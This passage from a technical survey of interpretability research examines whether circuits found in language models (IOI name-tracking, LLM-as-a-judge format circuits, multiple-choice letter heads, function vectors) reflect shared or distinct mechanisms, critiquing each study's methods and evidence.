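The original circuit had almost perfect accuracy on the new prompts, and its lead was larger than the full model's, about 2.6 times as large on TripleIO. Most heads in the isolated circuit also had similar attention patterns, with weights typically within 0.05 of their values on the original prompts. If Nainani and colleagues had looked only at the circuit, they could have concluded that GPT-2 small solves all three kinds of prompt in the same way.

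### S2 hacking

The circuit's high scores come from the way researchers isolate it. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject, "John" in the example. On a DoubleIO prompt it works like this:

1. In the full model, information about both repeated names reaches the later heads. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John".
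2. To isolate the circuit, the researchers replace everything that travels along other paths with averages. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit on prompts where only the subject occurs twice. Its only path into the duplicate-token heads therefore starts at the second "John".
3. The averages remove the information that "Mary" also occurs twice. Duplicate-token head 3.0 now favours "John", and so do induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, which come after it.
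4. Head 8.6 then attends more than twice as strongly to the second "John" as to the second "Mary". It steers the name movers away from "John", and they copy "Mary".

The second mention of the subject is always the wrong answer in these prompts, so the test itself gives the isolated circuit the information about which name to suppress. The circuit's heads behave much as before because the test has removed the main difference between the old and new prompts. That difference remains in the full model, where the name movers' attention shifts more.

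The reuse of the same heads in the isolated circuit therefore doesn't show that the circuit explains the full model. A transfer test needs to compare the circuit's behaviour with the model's on the new prompts, including the model's weaker performance. If the circuit scores well above the model, it may not explain how the model handles those prompts.

### The same heads with a different algorithm

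Nainani and colleagues then looked for the paths that the full model uses on the new prompts. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" added 10 edges to the original 110, and the circuit recovered 77% of the model's lead on DoubleIO. For TripleIO, they also restored the paths from the third "Mary", bringing the total to 20 added edges, and the circuit recovered 79%. The added edges lower the circuit's score because they let it suppress "Mary" as well, but they bring it closer to the model.

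Both new circuits contain all 26 original heads. Their edge overlap with the original circuit is 110/120 (92%) for DoubleIO and 110/130 (85%) for TripleIO. All the heads carry over partly because Nainani and colleagues started from the original circuit and added to it. But they also repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found that the same heads had the largest effects, so the reuse is probably real. The edge percentages depend more on how edges are counted. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* counts 1,041 edges in its version of the original circuit, because it splits each head into its query, key and value and includes MLP blocks.

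The three-step algorithm holds up less well on DoubleIO prompts than the list of heads does. GPT-2 small still prefers the right name on about 89% of these prompts, which it couldn't do if it dropped every repeated name. The model succeeds partly because two S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Both the model and the new DoubleIO circuit also did better when "Mary" came first in the opening clause, and previous-token head 2.2 mainly picked up whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues identify this head as a likely place where the model chooses between the two repeated names, but leave the details to later work.

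### Tracing a circuit for one prompt with ACC++

If name order affects what the heads do, a circuit averaged over many prompts may blend two different circuits. Franco and colleagues avoid averaging by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, builds on attention-causal communication, which explains a circuit by finding what made each head attend where it did.

The attention score for looking from position d back to position s splits into one term for each combination of an earlier component and a pair of directions in the head's matrix Ω:

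$$x_d^{\top}\Omega\, x_s = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} (o_c^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

Here o_c is what component c wrote at position d, and u_k and v_k are the k-th pair of directions, with strength σ_k. Each term is a candidate signal. For some models, the formula first needs an adjustment for the way they represent position. ACC++ then works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the prompt, and start from the components that write directly towards the right answer.
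2. For each head among them, list the candidate signals behind its attention to a particular token.
3. Rank the candidates by an estimate of how much each adds to the attention weight. The estimate averages gradients, much as EAP-IG does, and takes account of the other tokens competing for the head's attention.
4. Remove the candidates from the top of the list, and recompute the attention weight after each removal. Stop when it falls below a threshold.
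5. Keep the removed signals as edges, and repeat the process for the attention heads that wrote them.

Applying the same procedure at position s finds the signals that make the token there a good match. For English IOI, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight the token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 20 tokens to attend to, an even spread gives each 5%, so the method stops when the weight drops below 12.5%. The resulting circuits in GPT-2 small averaged 85 components and 154 edges.

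ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so its results don't depend on the choice of a second prompt, as those of activation patching do. But its main guarantee is narrower, because it finds signals whose removal changes where a head attends rather than a set of parts that can produce the answer alone. Franco and colleagues did check that removing the selected signals affected IOI performance more than removing random ones. The method also stops tracing at MLP blocks, so it can show that a block wrote a signal but not what caused the block to write it.

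### Clusters by name order and by wording

Franco and colleagues call the indirect object A and the subject B. A sentence that opens with "Mary and John", then repeats "John" and has the answer "Mary", follows the order ABBA. If it opens with "John and Mary", the order is BABA. They used 15 wordings in both orders and filled each of the 30 templates 100 times to make 3,000 prompts. Some wordings differ only in a phrase, such as "were working at" and "were commuting to". Others have a different structure, as in "The garden Jack and Kelly went to had a basketball. Jack gave it to".

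They traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, then listed the circuit's edges and the directions those edges used. For GPT-2 small, there are 658,944 possible entries. They measured the distance between two circuits as one minus the Jaccard index of their lists, and grouped the circuits with a standard clustering method that repeatedly merges the closest groups.

| Model | How the circuits grouped |
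|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | two clear clusters, ABBA and BABA, with no clear subgroups by wording |
| Pythia-160M | many small clusters that follow the wording, with little sign of a split by name order |
| Gemma-2-2B | some tendency to separate by name order, but no sharp division by order or wording |

The separation was clearer for edges than for components, and clearest for edges with their directions. This fits Nainani and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small uses the same heads across quite different prompts.

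Franco and colleagues originally wrote in their abstract that there was no single circuit for IOI. In the revised abstract, they claim more mildly that circuits for individual prompts form well-defined clusters, although their appendix captions still contrast circuit families with "a single universal IOI circuit". The revised claim fits the evidence better, because a clustering method can separate two groups of circuits that share most of their components.

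In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for "were working at the store" with one for "were commuting to the station", and most signals matched almost one to one. Both circuits use head 4.5 to handle the repeated name. The second prompt also repeats the word "to". In its circuit, head 4.5 acts on that word as well, and head 6.5 passes the result on. The computation does differ, but the change looks more like an adjustment for an extra repeated word than a new way of finding the right name.

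### Different signals into head 9.9

The GPT-2 clusters differ in a more central place, the signals reaching head 9.9. This layer 9 head, from the earlier example, is one of the original name movers. Franco and colleagues compared the head's combined incoming signals in a typical ABBA circuit and a typical BABA circuit. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was negative at the final "to" and close to zero at the name.

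The BABA example begins with "Jack and Kelly" and should end with "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with the "second item in a parallel pair" signal. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head in the original circuit, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In the ABBA example, the vaguer structural cues include tokens that mirror an earlier element or complete a sequence.

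Much of the rest is the same in the ABBA and BABA circuits. Head 5.9 receives almost identical signals in both, and the same five MLP blocks mark the correct name as a proper noun. Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit seems to do the same job as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit, since the two heads receive very similar signals.

### Whether the clusters are separate mechanisms

Random tracing errors probably don't explain the GPT-2 result, since they wouldn't make the circuits group by name order. Using a different method, Nainani and colleagues found a role for head 2.2 on DoubleIO prompts that also suggests GPT-2 small is sensitive to this order.

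Franco and colleagues don't report running the circuit from one cluster on prompts from the other. Such a test is needed because the copying experiments showed that circuits with different edges can do the same job. One option is to remove the "second item" signals on both kinds of prompt. If only the BABA answers got worse, that would be good evidence for separate mechanisms. Another is to keep only the signals from an ABBA circuit and check whether the model can still answer BABA prompts.

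The different signals could also come from one mechanism handling different inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, the duplicate-token heads pass on the position of the repeated name. That name is second in the opening clause of an ABBA prompt and first in a BABA prompt, so a single mechanism based on position would have to send different content for each. An addition mechanism likewise sends different digits for different sums. The negative similarity at head 9.9 is what we would expect if a single direction ran from "first name" to "second name".

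A sign reversal can't explain the whole result, because a component that only reversed the sign of what it wrote along one direction would contribute the same edge and direction to both circuits. The clusters exist because the circuits' lists of edges and directions differ, so GPT-2 small must also use some different edges or directions. It is still unclear whether these differences amount to a different algorithm.

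### How reliable the signal descriptions are

Franco and colleagues scored the machine-written descriptions for a large sample of signals. One model generates a short description from the 40 text snippets where a signal is strongest. A second model then classifies a mix of 20 of those snippets and 20 random ones by whether they fit the description. Franco and colleagues call a signal interpretable if the second model matches the strong snippets to the description significantly more often than the random ones.

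By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The standard is fairly low, since an imprecise description can pass if it does better than chance. For GPT-2 small, the second model's median accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The descriptions in the head 9.9 example didn't go through this scoring. Franco and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, write them for a few circuits they examined by hand. They also used Claude to help reduce each circuit to its most important paths.

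The paper prints ten of the snippets behind one "second item" signal, so readers can judge the label. The snippets are mostly computer code and formulas, with pairs such as "arr1" and "arr2", plus a biology text about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. They fit the label well, but none involves two people's names, so applying it to "Kelly" is a plausible extrapolation.

The ABBA descriptions are harder to assess because they are vague. The signals might be broad, or the labelling model might have failed to find a more exact description.

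### Query circuits

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, ran circuits from one prompt on another, but their aim was to find a query circuit, a small circuit that explains a model's answer to one particular prompt. EAP-IG did this poorly. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a circuit traced on one IOI prompt recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit based on scores averaged over the whole dataset recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset.

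Wu and Barez scored the edges on the original prompt and on up to nine variants, built a circuit from each set of scores, and ran all of these circuits on the original prompt. They kept the circuit that came closest to the full model. In one IOI example, the circuit traced on the original prompt failed on it, but small circuits traced on other prompts succeeded. They attribute the failure to noisy gradients and to EAP-IG scoring each edge separately. A difference between two EAP-IG circuits from single prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model handled the prompts differently.

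To measure closeness, they used a score that treats a circuit as wrong if it does either worse or better than the model. Let L be the lead of the right answer, M the full model, C the circuit, q the prompt and q′ a corrupted version. Then

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

Normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF) is 1 when the circuit matches the model, and it falls when the circuit's lead is larger or smaller than the model's. Such a score would have penalised the original IOI circuit for outperforming GPT-2 small on DoubleIO and TripleIO.

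For IOI, what Wu and Barez call paraphrases are other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. They involve different people and objects, so the experiment doesn't isolate a change in wording. The multiple-choice experiments come closer to testing rewording, because GPT-4o wrote nine new versions of each question. Circuits traced using these versions reached an average NDF of about 0.6 with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits traced only on the original question needed about 52% of the edges to do as well.

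Some circuits traced on a reworded question therefore work on the original. This doesn't show that a typical one would, because Wu and Barez always kept the best candidate. Picking the best of several would improve the results even if the circuits differed only by chance. To test whether chance explained the improvement, they added random noise to the original edge scores or swapped some edges at random. The circuits from reworded questions still did better, so rewording apparently changes the scores more usefully than noise does.

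Wu and Barez also compared seven IOI circuits of 500 edges each. One came from scores averaged over the whole dataset, one from a randomly chosen prompt, and five from that prompt's "paraphrases". Sixty-six edges appeared in all seven circuits, whereas seven random sets of that size would almost certainly share none. Across a wider comparison of IOI circuits, the average Jaccard index was around 0.3, which for two circuits of 500 edges means about 230 shared edges.

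The 66 shared edges support Wu and Barez's view that these circuits are variants of a common mechanism, but they are only 13% of each circuit. They may not be enough to do the task alone, just as the strict core wasn't enough in the largest copying model. The comparison also didn't include a circuit for an unrelated task, so we can't tell how many of the 66 are general-purpose edges.

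## Asking for the same judgment in different answer formats

In the name-tracking experiments, researchers changed the sentence but always asked the model for a name. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the answer format. This matters in practice because many developers use language models to grade text, including the output of other models, and some ask for a score while others ask for a yes or no.

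*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers conflict only mildly, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but the judgment became harsher when only the answer format changed.

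They hypothesize that a model forms one judgment in a shared set of components, and that separate branches near the output turn it into a number or a word. The branches would then cause the inconsistency.

### Tracing one circuit per answer format

Feldhus and colleagues studied five chat models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged whether a sentence is grammatical (the CoLA dataset), whether one sentence is consistent with another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how helpful a reply is (RewardBench) and how positive a review is (Yelp). Each task had a rating prompt and a classification prompt. The classification prompts asked for yes or no, except in MNLI, where the options were entailment, neutral and contradiction.

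To trace a circuit, they built minimal pairs of a clean and a corrupted prompt. Both prompts in a pair have the same template and the same number of tokens, but their texts deserve opposite verdicts, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The format is constant within a pair, so patching should pick out the parts that respond to the text. They measured the model's verdict by its expected rating, which weights each rating r by its probability:

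$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

They scored edges with position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), a relative of EAP that keeps edges at different tokens apart. This helps when a judgment depends on comparing two sentences in different parts of the prompt. For an attention head that carries information from position i to position j, the score is

$$m \cdot A_{j,i} \cdot \big(V_i^{\text{clean}} - V_i^{\text{corr}}\big)\cdot \nabla Z_j$$

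Here V is the content the head picks up at position i, A is its attention weight, and ∇Z is the rate at which the expected rating changes with the head's output at position j. The sign m is +1 or −1, depending on which prompt gets the higher rating, so that prompt pairs whose ratings differ in opposite directions don't cancel out. PEAP computes gradients only at the corrupted prompt, so it shares the weakness of plain EAP described earlier.

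The rating circuits mostly passed a sufficiency test. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 circuit edges to their clean values in a corrupted run recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while restoring random edges recovered almost none. The failures included Gemma-3-12B on RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama-3.1-8B on Yelp, where it peaked at about 40%.

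### The shared evaluator and the output branches

Feldhus and colleagues define the shared evaluator, which they call the Latent Evaluator, as everything that the rating circuit and the classification circuit for a task have in common. The rest of each circuit is its output branch:

$$C_{\text{evaluator}} = C_{\text{rate}} \cap C_{\text{class}}, \qquad C_{\text{rating branch}} = C_{\text{rate}} \setminus C_{\text{class}}$$

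For CoLA in Gemma-3-12B, the paper reports 17 attention heads. Three are shared by the rating and classification circuits, nine are only in the rating circuit, and five are only in the classification circuit. However, its detailed list has seven classification-only heads, which would make the total 19.

The roles of these heads fit the hypothesis only loosely. The three shared heads, 45.3, 46.12 and 47.7, are in the model's last three layers, while both output branches contain heads from as early as layer 6. The paper describes the shared heads as passing information to the position where the answer appears, so they seem to pass on a judgment rather than form it. The evaluation may happen in the middle layers' MLP blocks, many of which act on the tokens of the text being judged.

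Some heads also change category from one task to another. The STS-B circuits contain 25 heads, ten of which are shared, and four of those ten belong to the rating branch for CoLA. If a head's function were to format ratings, it should do so on both tasks.

### How much the definition settles in advance

Any two circuits that partly overlap have a shared part and two leftover parts, so this definition will nearly always produce an evaluator and two branches, even if the format never changes. When Feldhus and colleagues traced the CoLA rating circuit in Gemma-3-12B on two halves of the data, the top 100 edges overlapped by only 35%. Applying the definition to those two circuits would give an "evaluator" and two "output branches", although both circuits came from the same prompt template.

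They also report that the evaluator is stable when the cut-off changes, because the version based on the top 50 edges always lies inside the version based on the top 1,000. This too follows from the definition, because a circuit's top 50 edges are always among its top 1,000. Any edge the circuits share at the smaller cut-off is therefore also shared at the larger one.

Calling the shared part an evaluator also requires evidence that it does something specific to judging. In Gemma-3-12B, the rating circuits for CoLA and MNLI share 61% of their components, and those for CoLA and RewardBench share 49%. Li and Subramani found a similar average overlap, 56%, between unrelated tasks, although they used a different tracing method and smaller models.

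Feldhus and colleagues made a more direct comparison by tracing circuits for factual questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 200-edge circuits for StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require some inference, contained 82–90% of the evaluator's components. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for checking factual claims contained 78–92%. Random sets would contain about 5%. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that StrategyQA questions require evaluation, but the shared components could also be ones the model uses to answer questions in general.

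Comparing the circuits layer by layer gives better evidence for the split, since the definition doesn't determine where the unshared edges lie. Through the middle layers, the STS-B rating circuit overlapped with the STS-B yes-or-no circuit about as much as it did with the rating circuits for other tasks. In the final layers, it overlapped least with the yes-or-no circuit. Near the output, then, two circuits had more in common if they shared a format than if they shared a task, as we would expect if the model had a separate output branch for each format. Work on multilingual models, covered later, has found language-specific output stages.

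### Disabling the evaluator

If the evaluator is specific to judging, a model should keep its factual knowledge without it. Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the components shared by the evaluators for CoLA, MNLI and STS-B, then tested the models on factual questions. As a control, they disabled the same number of random heads and MLP blocks outside the evaluator. The table shows percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge and on CREAK, the set of true-or-false claims.

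| Model | Parts in the evaluator | Clinical, full model → evaluator off | Clinical, random parts off | CREAK, full model → evaluator off | CREAK, random parts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 | 20 | 82 → 84 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 | 22 | 79 → 48 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 | 56 | 81 → 80 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 | 63 | 87 → 81 | 75 |
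| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 | 80 | 83 → 83 | 81 |

In every model except Gemma-3-12B, disabling the evaluator generally did less harm than disabling random parts, and Feldhus and colleagues conclude that these four models have a modular evaluator. But this comparison is a weak test. In the two smallest models, disabling eight or ten random parts reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, so Qwen2.5-7B passed even though its accuracy on clinical knowledge fell by 30 points. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling either the evaluator or random parts didn't have much effect.

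The random parts could also come from any depth, and early MLP blocks may matter more to everything a model does. With two random blocks disabled, Qwen2.5-14B's clinical score had a standard deviation of 31 points over three trials, which hints at large differences between blocks. A control matched for depth would be fairer.

Gemma-3-12B clearly fails the test. Disabling only its three shared heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points on three sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, while disabling three random heads had almost no effect. When the models had to complete a factual statement without answer options, disabling the whole evaluator lowered accuracy by 11 points in Gemma-3-12B and 13 in Gemma-3-27B, and disabling random parts again made little difference. Gemma-3-27B counts as modular in the paper, but its evaluator also seems to matter for recalling facts.

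Feldhus and colleagues also argue that judgment collapses without the evaluator. They tested this with a different procedure, replacing the values on the evaluator's edges, one edge after another, with values from the corrupted prompt. They had selected these edges for their effect on the rating, and the corrupted prompt deserves the opposite verdict, so a collapse is unsurprising. They don't report a random control for this test. Replacing edges also harmed classification much less than rating, which they attribute to redundant paths for classification.

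### Moving a judgment from one format to another

The most direct test transfers activations between formats. Feldhus and colleagues ran a model on a rating prompt whose text deserved a high score and saved the activations of the evaluator's components. They then ran it on a classification prompt that it would normally answer with "No" or another negative label, replacing the same components' activations with the saved ones. If the evaluator's judgment doesn't depend on format, the answer should become positive. The table shows how often it did, in percent. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

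| Model | CoLA | MNLI | STS-B | Yelp | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100* | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25* | 4 | – | 0 | 22* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92* | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5* |

The transfer works very well in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other four models, it changes more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 cases. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the judgment also arrives in the failed cases, but that the output branch can't turn it into a single label. They point to MNLI, where the late components in Gemma-3-27B spread their output over three competing labels. But Qwen2.5-7B succeeds on MNLI with the same three labels, and Gemma-3-27B also fails on CoLA and Yelp, which only need a yes or no.

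Even a successful result has another possible explanation. Many evaluator components act on the tokens of the text being judged, so overwriting those components may replace part of the model's representation of a bad sentence with that of a good one. The rest of the model could then compute a new judgment from the good sentence instead of receiving a finished judgment.

Transfers in the opposite direction, from classification to rating, rarely changed the model's most likely rating. In 22 of 24 cases, fewer than 7% of ratings rose to 4 or 5, although the expected rating often rose slightly. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench (58%) and Gemma-3-12B on STS-B (38%). In Qwen2.5-7B, where transfer from rating to classification worked well, the reverse transfer on CoLA lowered the expected rating by 0.64.

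A steering experiment by Feldhus and colleagues suggests why. They computed a direction by averaging the difference between high-verdict and low-verdict activations at the evaluator's components, then added twice this direction while the model rated other texts. A direction computed from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on MNLI from 2.75 to 4.94. But a direction computed from yes-or-no answers about sentence similarity didn't reliably raise similarity ratings in any model, with changes ranging from −0.78 to +0.43. In Gemma-3-12B, it did no better than random directions.

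Feldhus and colleagues take this failure as support for separate output branches. However, the model was answering a rating prompt, so its rating branch was already in use, and that branch had responded to directions from other rating tasks. The direction itself is more likely the problem. The two answer formats may share components that represent the verdict differently in each format. The failure could also have a more mundane cause, since the two prompts word their questions differently and the added vectors may have landed on tokens with different roles.

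Feldhus and colleagues also claim that the judgment can be read out whatever format the prompt requests, but they tested this only with rating prompts. They trained a single direction in one head to reproduce the model's own ratings, then correlated it with human labels on three datasets. The direction did fairly well, but the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by the model's probabilities, had a higher correlation in 13 of 15 cases. Developers who want steadier grades could therefore start with the expected rating.

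### Rewording the prompt and renaming its labels

Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether their rating circuits depend on the wording. The first variant changes the instruction from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to a request to rate the sentence's grammatical acceptability. The second also renames the field labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:", and rephrases the question. For the top 100 edges, the table shows each new circuit's overlap with the original alongside the split-half ceiling.

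| Model and task | Split-half ceiling | Instruction reworded | Field labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 65% | 54% | 43% |

Averaged over the six rows, the overlaps are 65%, 62% and 42%. Rewording the instruction reduces overlap about as much as resampling the data does, and renaming the labels reduces it clearly more. But on STS-B, rewording alone put the overlap 15 to 18 points below the ceiling in both models. The smaller halves probably also make the ceilings too low, which would explain why two of the reworded circuits exceeded theirs.

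The drop in the last column may not be due to the labels alone. For MNLI, the original prompt asks how logically consistent the second sentence is, while the new one asks how far it follows from the first. A sentence can be consistent with another without following from it, so the task also changed slightly. Component overlap after renaming was still 51–66%. Feldhus and colleagues didn't run a transfer test between the renamed and original prompts, so it is unclear whether the mechanism changed.

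### Answer letters in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions separate the judgment from the answer format more cleanly, because the model must work out which option is right and then name its label. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues did the early work on this in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They found heads that carry information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. Later "correct letter" heads use this information to attend to that option's letter and raise its score.

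Lieberum and colleagues could compress what makes Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to A, B, C or D into three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list. If so, the compressed version should also work with other labels. Changing the punctuation between options made no real difference, but with random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads hardly seemed to contribute, and Chinchilla did the task poorly. They concluded that the dimensions encode partly the order of the options and partly the letters A to D.

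Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues later found signs of two stages in smaller open models (*Answer, Assemble, Ace*, 2024). In Olmo 7B Instruct, they patched activations at the final token position between prompts that differed only in where the correct option appeared. Layer 24 determined the answer, mainly through a single head, both on a task of matching colours to letters and on a harder benchmark. When they relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed that the model at first favoured A, B, C or D, although none of these letters labelled an option. It switched to the correct symbol at layer 29, and Qwen2.5-1.5B switched similarly at layer 23.

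Patching led to the same conclusion. Patching in activations from a prompt with random letters made the model switch to the new letter only from layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when the labels changed from letters to numbers and the right option stayed in place. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes which option is right and layer 29 encodes its symbol. This supports a late output stage without relying on a definition of that stage as the parts two circuits don't share. But they analysed only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't establish that wrong answers arise at this stage. The best sign that they can is behavioural, as every model they tested could name the right colour perfectly in words, but some couldn't reliably choose its letter.

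Even the space before the answer letter can affect measured accuracy. Many models have separate tokens for "D" and for "D" with a space in front, and researchers differ on which they score. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two in 15 models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Every model was more accurate when the token with the space was scored, usually by less than three points. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gained more than 11 points. The paper compared only answers, not the mechanisms behind them, but anyone tracing a multiple-choice circuit has to pick one of these tokens as the target, so two studies of the same question may be explaining the scores of different tokens.

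## Setting a task by examples or by instruction

Every prompt in the answer-format experiments described its task in words. A prompt can instead show worked examples without stating the task. After ten pairs such as "hot → cold", most models will give the opposite of the next word. The table shows both ways of setting the antonym task, along with a bare prompt that sets no task.

| What sets the task | Prompt | Average accuracy |
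|---|---|---|
| Ten examples | hot → cold, big → small, eight more pairs, salty → | 85% |
| An instruction | Provide a word that is the semantic opposite. salty → | 85% |
| Nothing | salty → | 8% |

The accuracies are averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over about 50 simple tasks, reported in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025). Davidson and colleagues compared function vectors to test whether equal success reflects a shared mechanism. Function vectors are built from attention-head outputs and make a model do a task when added to a prompt that doesn't state it.

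### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method for prompts with examples. For antonyms, it works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts with antonym examples, keep those it answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "small" might follow "hot". The prompt keeps its layout and vocabulary but no longer shows the task.
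3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head, over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up those heads' averages for antonyms. The sum is the antonym function vector.

Write ā for head j's average output on task t, p̃ for a shuffled prompt, y for the right answer and A for the set of top heads. Then

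$$\text{effect}(j) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_j := \bar a_j^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^{\,t}$$

The ranking averages over tasks, so the same heads supply every function vector and only their outputs differ from task to task.

Todd and colleagues built the vector for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, from the top ten of its 448 attention heads. They added it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way up the layers. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. On prompts with shuffled examples, it rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. These figures cover only the queries that GPT-J could answer with ten examples, so they indicate how much of that ability the vector carries.

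The vectors also worked in other layouts, though less evenly. Across 20 new templates, bare-prompt accuracy averaged 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The antonym vector worked in running text too. Without it, GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with it, GPT-J did so 68% of the time.

Function vectors suit some tasks much better than others. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that they worked well in Llama 2-Chat for antonyms and capital cities, but poorly for removing toxic language from a sentence. When the task was to continue a negative sentence positively, the vector pushed the model the wrong way. Function vectors did worst on tasks where no small group of attention heads had much effect.

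The attention heads that Todd and colleagues ranked highest mostly attend to the answers in the examples. An instruction contains no such answers, so either these heads get information about the task from somewhere else or the model relies on different heads.

### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions in 12 Llama and OLMo models with one to eight billion parameters, using about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. They used a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to generate many possible instructions for each task from examples. For each smaller model, they kept the five instructions that worked best and averaged the heads' outputs over prompts containing them.

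An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they replaced it with text of similar length and probability that didn't describe the task. The replacement was a string of unrelated tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia or an instruction for another task. They scored every head against all three replacements, with both short and long instructions, and took the 20 heads with the highest average scores.

The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They generally worked better in chat models than in base models. For the four main models, the table compares the heads these vectors came from with the top 20 heads for examples. The chance figures use the formula from the discussion of overlap.

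| Models | Heads in the model | Shared heads among the top 20 | Shared by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base and chat | 672 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 1,024 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The top heads for instructions and the top heads for examples overlap at least ten times as much as chance would produce, but most heads appear in only one of the two sets. Some of the mismatch could be noise, since the instruction heads had effects two to five times weaker on average. Davidson and colleagues ran each setting only once and don't report how much two sets found from separate halves of the same data would overlap. But the instruction heads changed little between short and long instructions, so noise probably isn't the main explanation.

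The choice of corrupted prompt is a bigger concern. Shuffled antonym examples still show that the answer should be a single word of a certain type, which helps explain why GPT-J got 39.1% right on shuffled prompts. A fragment of Wikipedia doesn't show this, so some of the instruction heads may supply the type of answer, which the example heads never had to restore. Instructions for other tasks match shuffled examples more closely. Davidson and colleagues note that one of the three replacements identified somewhat different heads from the other two, and suggest that this is why.

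They also added both vectors to the same prompt. In three of the four main models, this raised accuracy more than either vector did alone, so the vectors may carry different information. But adding one vector twice sometimes worked just as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger push in the same direction.

### Mixing heads and activations

A function vector depends on which heads are used and which prompts their outputs are averaged over. Davidson and colleagues built two kinds of mixed vector, one by averaging the instruction heads' outputs over prompts with examples, and the other by averaging the example heads' outputs over prompts with instructions.

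Both did worse than the ordinary vectors, but the first kind lost less accuracy in most tests. If a single mechanism worked out the task from either kind of prompt, both searches would be attempts to find the same heads, and we wouldn't expect one mixture to be consistently better. Davidson and colleagues conclude that inferring a task from an instruction relies on heads that play a minor role with examples, and that the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

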